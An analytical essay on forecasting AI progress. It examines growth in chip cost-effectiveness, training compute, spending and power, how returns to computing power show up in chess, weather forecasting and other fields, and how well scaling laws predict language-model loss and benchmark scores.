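Many critics argue that exponential growth in hardware must be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits.

Developments since the end of Dennard scaling support him so far. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, from 2016, with the GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The newer chip costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. That is an average gain of 49% a year for nine years, during which clock speeds hardly rose. Epoch's measure weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so switching to less precise numbers could not by itself have produced this gain. Much of it came from circuits specialised for neural networks. Specialisation probably can't provide such gains indefinitely,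 because a chip that already spends most of its area on the useful operations has little left to convert.

Kurzweil doesn't say when the next technology will arrive, which weakens his reply. A series of S-curves can have long flat stretches between them, and growth looks smooth in hindsight partly because people choose to chart the measure that kept growing. Computing per dollar and clock speed both rose exponentially for decades, but only computing per dollar kept improving after 2005.

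The critics have a similar problem predicting when improvement will level off, because an S-curve looks exponential at first and past prices contain little information about the height of the ceiling. If most technologies levelled off soon after they began to improve, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts should have been far too optimistic, but they were only slightly too optimistic beyond eleven years. That supports the critics a little, and the 13 missing technologies might have supported them more. For the next ten years, the safest forecast is probably continued exponential improvement at somewhat below the historical rate, with a wide margin of error.

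### Chips, budgets and longer training runs

Hardware improvement accounts for only a small part of the growth in computing used for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a leading language model, has grown 5× a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5× a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49× yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the total, although the two estimates cover different periods.

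Part of the extra cost comes from longer training runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5× annual growth in total cost by 1.4 gives 2.5× annual growth in spending per month of training, mostly because companies use more chips and more expensive ones.

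| Source of growth | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7× |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 5× |
| More spending per month of training | 2.5× | 98× |
| All three together | 5.2× | about 3,900× |

Better value for money accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for about three-quarters. These shares compare the logarithms of the two factors, which is the best method when factors multiply.

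Hardware's share of the growth in training compute can also be measured by the speed of each chip, regardless of its price. Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, chips became 1.41× as fast, developers used 1.69× as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53× as long. Multiplied together, these figures give growth of about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× Epoch found by measuring training compute directly. The results differ because Epoch doesn't know all three figures for every model. Among models with all three, the product grew by 4.27× a year. Chip speed again accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth, but faster chips also cost more, so some of that share comes from higher spending.

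*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by about 2.5× a year, because each year they had 1.6× as many chips and each chip was 1.6× as fast. Their hardware cost grew by 1.9× a year, and their power needs doubled annually. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 1.3× a year (2.5 divided by 1.9), close to Epoch's lower estimate.

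These sources all attribute most of the growth in compute to higher spending, but they disagree about how fast budgets have grown. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen by 2.4× a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Over five years, the cost would multiply by 80 at that rate and by 525 at 3.5× a year. That difference affects a forecast of total compute far more than any plausible surprise in chip prices would.

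### How long can budgets keep growing?

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants the best model by a fixed date can start now and train for longer, or wait for better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* yields useful computation proportional to *T* × *e*^(−*gT*), because it has to use the technology available *T* years before the deadline. This is greatest when *T* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by 3× a year and hardware by 1.35×, or about 4× together, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months.

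On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. All else equal, growth in training compute would then drop from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would strain their budgets further.

Those budgets are already growing more slowly. Quarterly figures in Epoch AI's chip sales data add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending tripled in 2024 but rose by only about 60% in 2025. Better chips partly compensated, because a dollar bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024. Across all AI chips, hardware improvement therefore contributed more to the growth in total computing power that year than increased spending did, whereas spending usually contributes more to the growth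 in computing power used for training runs.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Not all of it is for AI. If the total kept growing at 77% a year, it would match the annual output of the US economy, roughly $30 trillion, in about six and a half years. The growth rate therefore has to fall well before then, although spending could stay very high.

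The total supply of computing power sets another limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the largest training run grows by 5× a year and the supply of new chips by 2.5×, the share of that supply used by the largest run doubles every year. This can continue while the share is small, but the chips are also needed to serve customers and run experiments.

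Those chips also need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that power capacity has grown by 2.3× a year and computing per watt by about 1.4×. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends they measured continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and contain $200 billion of hardware.

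Because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, forecasters can look at construction plans as well as past growth. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would be about 6 million by then, so Hyperion alone would not keep the trend going. However, another company may build something larger, and developers can spread a training run over several sites.

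A shortage of memory chips could also hold back construction. An AI processor can work only as fast as it receives data, so manufacturers package it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialised form of the DRAM in ordinary computers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and new factories take years to build. Memory prices are harder to forecast than transistor prices. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM got cheaper almost as fast as transistors, with a drift of −0.45, but its volatility was 0.38. At those values, the price of DRAM would rise in about one year in eight, compared with one in fifty for transistors.

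Memory also complicates the measurement of progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. The second figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast based only on arithmetic speed would have underestimated the growth in capacity to run agents.

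If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, training compute would increase only as fast as performance per dollar. At 1.49× a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years, instead of the 17 months it takes at 5× a year. It might take even longer, because chipmakers would have less revenue to pay for ever larger research teams. And if Wright's law is causal, slower growth in production would also slow the fall in prices.

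## How much does ten times more computing power buy?

Better chips, larger budgets and longer runs can multiply computing power by ten, but how much this improves results has to be measured separately. The most direct evidence from outside language models comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compares the performance of computer systems in five fields with the computing power behind them. In all five, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly fixed improvement, so exponential growth in computing accompanied roughly linear progress.

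### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

For chess and Go, Thompson and colleagues measured performance by Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results against rated opponents. For weather, they used the average error in temperature forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). For protein folding, they used scores from a competition in which programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, with 100 meaning a perfect match. For oil, they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry.

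In each field, they fitted a straight line:

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope *b* is the gain from ten times more computing.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Data points | Variation explained | Growth in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 22 | 94% | 51% |
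| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% | 145% |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% | 70% |

The structure of the problems explains much of this pattern. A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each player has ten moves to consider at each turn, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking five ahead takes 100,000. Ten times more computing power therefore lets the program look one move further ahead, however far it already looks.

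Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how conditions in each box affect its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes takes eight times as much computing power, so a tenfold increase shrinks each dimension by a factor of only about 2.2. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 1 km boxes, a common goal among forecasters, would need about 2,000 times as much computing power.

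### How long does one more degree take?

NOAA's average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, cutting the error to 2.0°F would take about 1,000 times more computing power. NOAA's computing power grew 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. At that pace, the cut would take about 17 years, which is close to the past rate of one degree every sixteen years.

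The straight line can't continue indefinitely. It reaches zero error after nine more tenfold increases in computing, but no computer can make forecasts perfect, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow as a forecast runs forward. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, the form economists usually assume, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same percentage, here about 8%. It fits the past almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation, but it implies that cutting the error by another degree would take about 91,000 times more computing.

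| Growth in computing power | Years to cut the error from 3°F to 2°F, straight line | Same, power law |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 | 16 |
| 51% a year, NOAA's past rate | 17 | 28 |
| Doubles every two years | 20 | 33 |
| 35% a year | 23 | 38 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's lower estimate of growth in performance per dollar for AI chips, so it roughly describes a forecasting centre with a flat budget. The two formulas fit the past about equally well, but the dates they give for the next degree differ by 6 to 15 years, even if we know exactly how fast hardware will improve.

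### Hardware and software improved together

Software improved over the same decades as hardware, and this kind of regression can't separate their effects. Suppose computing power grows tenfold every seven years, which adds 121 Elo points, and better software adds another 121 over the same period. A regression of ratings on computing power would give a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase and explain all the variation, so software would seem to have contributed nothing. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this in their conclusion, where they attribute the gains to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

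Thompson and colleagues defend their causal claim with engineering tests. To find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts, NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours, and it uses such results when it applies for funding. They add that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, and would be unlikely to do so unless they were convinced that more computing helped. These are good reasons to believe that more computing improves results, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement came from computing.

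Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so a stricter test compares changes between successive observations. The gain per tenfold increase in computing power was still 209 Elo points in Go, but in chess it fell to 93 points, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. For weather, the gain was 0.21°F in three-day forecasts, with no statistically significant effect in forecasts four to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues note that the test misses delayed benefits, such as when programmers need years to make full use of a new machine. The smaller figures may therefore be too low, but they give little support to the claim that computing explains nearly all the progress in chess.

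The weather data also reflect changes in method. According to the Weather Prediction Center's *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts*, the errors come from forecasts the Center issued, rather than from the raw output of a computer model. The Center's main statistical guidance changed during the 1990s, and it has no error figures for 1996 or 1997. For computing power, Thompson and colleagues counted the capacity of NOAA's whole computer system, not just the part used for these forecasts.

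Protein folding has the least data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five programs, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. They had to estimate the figure for the first AlphaFold from another program. DeepMind redesigned the system between the two versions, so the new design may account for much of the difference in their scores.

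An experiment by the Rosetta@home project, which runs on volunteers' computers, avoids this problem because it varied only the amount of computing and kept the method the same. Thompson and colleagues report coefficients of 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each tenfold increase in computing added 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, not the 3% to 8% they describe. For the hardest proteins, the kind used in the main regression, the gain was 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 in that regression. Rosetta used the extra computing to generate more candidate shapes, and a different method might have used it better. Still, the gap suggests that most of the 6.7 points came from new methods that could make use of more computing.

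BP's result is the least useful for forecasting. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four oil companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its success rate often jumped between 0% and 100%, leaving only BP. Their model also includes a downward trend of 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. BP's computing grew by 70% a year, which at 43 points per tenfold increase adds only about 10 points a year. Taken literally, the model implies that BP's success rate falls by about 4 points a year even as its computing grows.

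### A modern chess program on an old computer

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because anyone can run a modern program at the speed of an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, which Thompson and colleagues cite, Hippke (2020) did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, by limiting how many positions it could search. He estimated that on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994, the program would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997.

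Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, later moved the date to 1997, which may be too cautious. In his measurements, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level when searching somewhere between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move. By his figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search that many in 11 to 22 seconds, and championship players have minutes per move.

Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, about 32,000 times as many as the Pentium. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that difference should be worth nearly 1,100 points, but the Pentium's better software made up for it. The comparison is rough because the two programs do different amounts of work on each position. Even so, software must matter much more than the regression suggests, since computing power accounts for all but 12% of the variation in the regression.

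Hippke's experiment also shows how much the same program improves with more computing power. He repeatedly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search and measured how far its rating fell.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 to 2,802 | about 750 points |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | about 330 points |
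| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | about 80 points |

Each tenfold increase in computing power improves a fixed chess program less than the one before. The historical record looks closer to a straight line on a logarithmic scale because programmers kept writing better programs as computers got faster. The curve also varies between programs. Gains stayed high up to about four million positions per move for Houdini 3, a 2013 program, compared with about one million for Stockfish.

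Progress in Go also combined better methods with faster machines. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising lines of play more deeply, and Go programs improved sharply. Two years later, the developers of MoGo ran this method on supercomputers. Better software made more hardware worth buying, so even a perfect regression could not divide the gain between the two.

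### Linear on which scale?

A 400-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the 242 points gained from each tenfold increase in computing power multiplied a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. As computing power grew exponentially, ratings rose linearly, while the odds grew exponentially but more slowly than computing power. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that computing has "diminishing returns" in chess means little unless it specifies the unit.

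The exponent also depends on where a scale puts its zero, and the Elo scale has no natural zero. Thompson and colleagues estimate that Elo ratings grow with computing power raised to the power 0.05, or about 12% for each tenfold increase. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, no prediction about any game would change, but the exponent would be smaller. Thompson and colleagues compare their exponents with the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists estimate for the effect of physical capital on national income. That comparison has little meaning for chess and Go, though it makes more sense for temperature errors, which have a natural zero.

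The results users care about may follow neither scale. A program that starts level with the world champion and gains 242 points raises its expected score from 50% to 80%. In 2021, the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached, which implies an expected score of about 98% against a player at that human peak. Another 242 points would raise it only to 99.5%. The cost of the hardware used for chess also fell as further gains mattered less, after peaking in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov.

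In other fields, the value of a gain depends on the decision it informs. Cutting the error in a temperature forecast by a third of a degree matters little to a farmer on most nights, but could save a crop when the forecast is close to freezing. In oil exploration, each percentage point of success is worth about the same as the last. An offshore well costs $650 million on average, so avoiding one more dry hole in every hundred saves about $6.5 million per well drilled.

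These thresholds can make steady progress look sudden. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. At that rate, a program needs about 21 years to go from scoring 9% against the champion to scoring 91%, but its first match win comes somewhere in the middle and makes the news. A forecaster who plotted ratings could have seen the win coming, but would have seen almost no progress for decades by watching only match results.

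### Weather forecasts that need less computing

Since Thompson and colleagues published their results, weather forecasting has broken the pattern they found. On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service alongside its physics-based model. AIFS was trained on how past weather developed. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast.

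The AI model's advantage has held up in daily use. Haiden and Chevallier found in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors in forecasts several days ahead were typically 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's. Its rain forecasts were as good as physics-based ones made half a day to a day later. It also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better, but tended to underestimate their strength.

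The power-law version of the NOAA regression implies that cutting errors by 5% to 15% would take 4 to 100 times more computing, or roughly 4 to 11 years of growth at NOAA's past rate. ECMWF achieved such gains while cutting the energy for each forecast, whereas a forecaster who extended NOAA's trend in 2017 would have expected them to require larger supercomputers. The comparison is loose because the two centres measure different errors.

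NOAA has had similar results. NOAA (2025) says its learned model needs about 0.3% of the computing that its main physics-based model uses. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a version that produces 31 forecasts at once, to show the range of possible weather, extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours with 9% of the usual computing.

Part of the saving comes from larger boxes. ECMWF's learned model has a grid spacing of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based one. By the rule that halving the width of the boxes takes eight times the computing, running the physics-based model at 30 km would cut the computing almost fortyfold, though its forecasts would be worse. The physics-based model "remains indispensable" for fine detail, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

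Scientists still disagree about how well learned models forecast extreme weather. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that learned models underestimated record-breaking heat more than physics-based models did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that this comparison was unfair. Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimise squared error, so the models predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes.

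Wessel and colleagues instead compared sets of forecasts for 2022. They found that 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based set, compared with 9–17% for the learned model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts still did worse on broader measures of extremes. This is strong evidence about heat, but it covers only one year and doesn't address the weakness in cyclone intensity.

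The running cost also excludes the computing that these models depend on. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models mostly rely on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and on the physics-based system's estimates of current conditions. In February, ECMWF (2026) presented slides listing a one-off cost of 15 billion for ERA5, about 83,000 times the 180,000 listed for a single physics-based forecast. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told TechSpot that much of the learned models' skill comes from training on such data, and that the reported savings exclude training.

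ECMWF's learned model still depends closely on its physics-based system. In 2026, an upgrade to the physics-based system produced a more accurate estimate of current conditions, but the learned model's forecasts got worse when they started from it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding five months of data from the new system to the training. Errors in Arctic surface temperatures were still up to 30% larger than before when measured against the new system's estimates, although the losses were smaller when measured against observations.

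## Can a language model's abilities be predicted from the computing power used to train it?

In chess and weather forecasting, methods changed while computers got faster, so nobody could cleanly separate the effects of the two. Researchers can run a better experiment with language models by training hundreds of them with the same method and changing only their size and the amount of text. A model's average error at predicting text follows a simple formula based on these two quantities. Its scores on particular tests are harder to predict, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

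### A formula for the loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, but the loss on real text can't reach zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.

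Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Their sum is the reducible loss.

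Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split between model size and text by substituting the budget into the loss formula and setting the derivative to zero. With that split, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β).

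Hoffmann's unrounded values, 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β, give an exponent of −0.155, so ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponent of −0.178 raises the cut to 34%. They also calculated that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed that the margins should be over forty times wider, but it also confirmed Hoffmann's main conclusion that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

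As compute grows, the total loss falls by a much smaller percentage than its reducible part. To test their theory, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Under the corrected formula, its loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times more compute would lower the loss by 2.7%, to 1.92. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%.

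If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 5× a year, the reducible loss halves in about two and a half years. If compute grew only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year, halving the loss would take nearly ten years.

Extrapolating the formula adds further error. *Skaling* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little compute and tested it on 112 that used much more. When the ratio of model size to training text was close to the best one, the formula's predictions were off by 3.5% on average, compared with 0.9% for a newer formula. The models and data differed from Chinchilla's, but an error of 3.5% is larger than the gain Chinchilla would get from ten times more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the older formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs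 widened.

### From loss to test scores

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two stages used in most forecasts of test scores. Researchers first fit a model's loss as a function of training compute. They then fit the score as a function of the loss, often with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for random guessing and levels off near the maximum score.

A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted ability where the curve is steep. DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher with about as much compute as Chinchilla, but with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, just 1.3% above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. A forecaster who got the loss wrong by 1.3% could therefore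 easily get such a score wrong by seven points. The comparison also shows that compute alone doesn't determine a model's abilities, even for models trained by the same company within a short time.

For a worked example, suppose that scores on a four-choice test follow this curve, where *L* is the loss:

score = 25% + 75%/(1 + *e*^(20(*L* − 2.1)))

At a loss of 2.1, the score is 62.5%, and a 1% error in the loss changes the forecast by about eight percentage points, compared with less than one point at a loss of 1.9 or 2.3. But if all of a forecaster's models have losses above 2.3, their scores are barely better than guessing, and the forecaster can't tell at what loss scores will start to rise.

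Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two-stage method with formulas that predict scores directly from compute. The two-stage forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, while the best direct formula missed by 1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into scores.

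### The 39% result

Even the relation between loss and score is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably in 18 of them (39%), meaning that they lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

Scores on the other 28 tasks did not improve predictably. On some tasks, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, and on others they changed direction. Some scores improved but varied too much to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply.

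The patterns also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in another group's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. One difference was that Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices. On another test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training data looked better.

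The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments and counts breakthrough tasks as failures, even though the models improved on them. Some other tasks may show no trend only because the models were too similar. In the second group's results, BoolQ scores showed no trend over a narrow range of losses, but a trend emerged over Gadre's wider range. The figure therefore probably understates how many tasks eventually improve with scale. It is better evidence of how often a forecaster with a few small models will find a trend worth extrapolating.

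More flexible methods can predict some of the irregular changes in scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that scores on some tasks improve with scale while others level off or get worse. In the paper, a neural network trained on the score histories of public models predicted later scores with an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves. Forecasters can use such a network without knowing why a task's scores follow a particular pattern, but they then have little warning of when the pattern will change.

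### Are sudden gains real?

Breakthrough tasks are the hardest to forecast and have caused the longest debate. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their version for prompted tasks, in which models perform at random until they reach a certain scale and then perform well above random. If many important abilities appear this way, they can't be predicted from the performance of small models.

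Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps could result from how answers are scored. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
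|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Measuring the token probabilities would show that the model improves steadily on each token, even though it seems to learn the task suddenly.

Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, and that smoother scoring doesn't remove it, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that others attribute many of the gains to larger models' skill at learning from examples in the prompt, and to later training in following instructions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth metrics and in models' internal workings during training.

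The scoring explanation only partly reassures forecasters. The user of a computer program needs every line to work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, and that score does jump. The smoother measure can start improving years before the score does. But to predict when the score will jump, forecasters would also need to know how the two are related near the top of the scale, where nobody has data yet.

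### Forecasts that worked

Several groups have since predicted scores fairly well. Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their direct formula is:

−log(score) = *A*/*C*^α

*C* is training compute. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.3, ten times more compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. With each tenfold increase, a model that starts at 6% would rise to 25%, then to 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%, so the gain shrinks from 25 points in the middle of the range to 8 near the top.

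The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, with half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When fitting the formula, they left out results less than five points better than guessing because these were too noisy. This is sensible for estimating a curve, but it means the method can't be used to predict when a model will begin to master a task.

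*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a similar success with a different kind of model. A training run with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves matched their predictions for both loss and test scores.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts for problems where the model has to write out an answer. Using Pythia, a family of eight public models, they retrospectively predicted how the model trained with the most compute performed on maths problems from the results of models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when at least one of those models had used about a hundredth or more of the target model's compute. Without such a model, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

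According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's average results on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

Another approach replaces the loss with a measure closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a good solution to a problem, one token at a time, and record its predictions for each next token. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict the solution's tokens better than a weaker model does.

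They tested this on one model with seven billion parameters, using early versions of it to predict its final scores after about 18 times as much training. The new measures had a typical error of 2.4 points, against 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test, their forecast missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. All the data came from a single training run, so the results don't show whether the new measures work for larger models.

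In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than the score a particular model will get. They use thousands of public models, most of which various developers have adapted in their own ways. For each of six benchmarks, they fit an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under twice Chinchilla's compute, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition maths.

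They then checked whether a boundary fitted to older models held for those released over the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, the boundary kept rising. These results are encouraging but limited, because they tested only new models whose training compute fell within the range of the older ones. Across all six benchmarks, the share below the boundary missed 98% by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute, which is a smaller improvement than one might expect.

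### Why the findings differ

Scores can look both predictable and unpredictable partly because averaging hides irregularities that point in different directions. Gadre and colleagues reported that the average error across tasks in their experiments followed the loss closely, but Lourie and colleagues later found that most of the individual tasks were irregular. If forecasts for 46 tasks typically missed by six points each, and the misses were independent, the forecast of the average would miss by less than one point. A company can therefore know roughly how good its next model will be overall without knowing whether it will be able to do a particular job.

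The successful forecasts also extrapolate over fairly small increases in training compute. The table shows how long each increase would take if compute grew as fast as it recently has at the largest developers, and if it grew only as fast as performance per dollar.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Time at 5× a year | Time at 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | 6.7× | 14 months | 5 years |
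| Patel and colleagues, one training run | 18× | 22 months | 7 years |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, maths problems | about 100× | 3 years | 12 years |

These times are generous, because they assume that developers keep using the same method. They are long enough to plan the next model or two, but a twenty-year forecast would have to cover growth by a factor of about 2,900, even at 1.49× a year.

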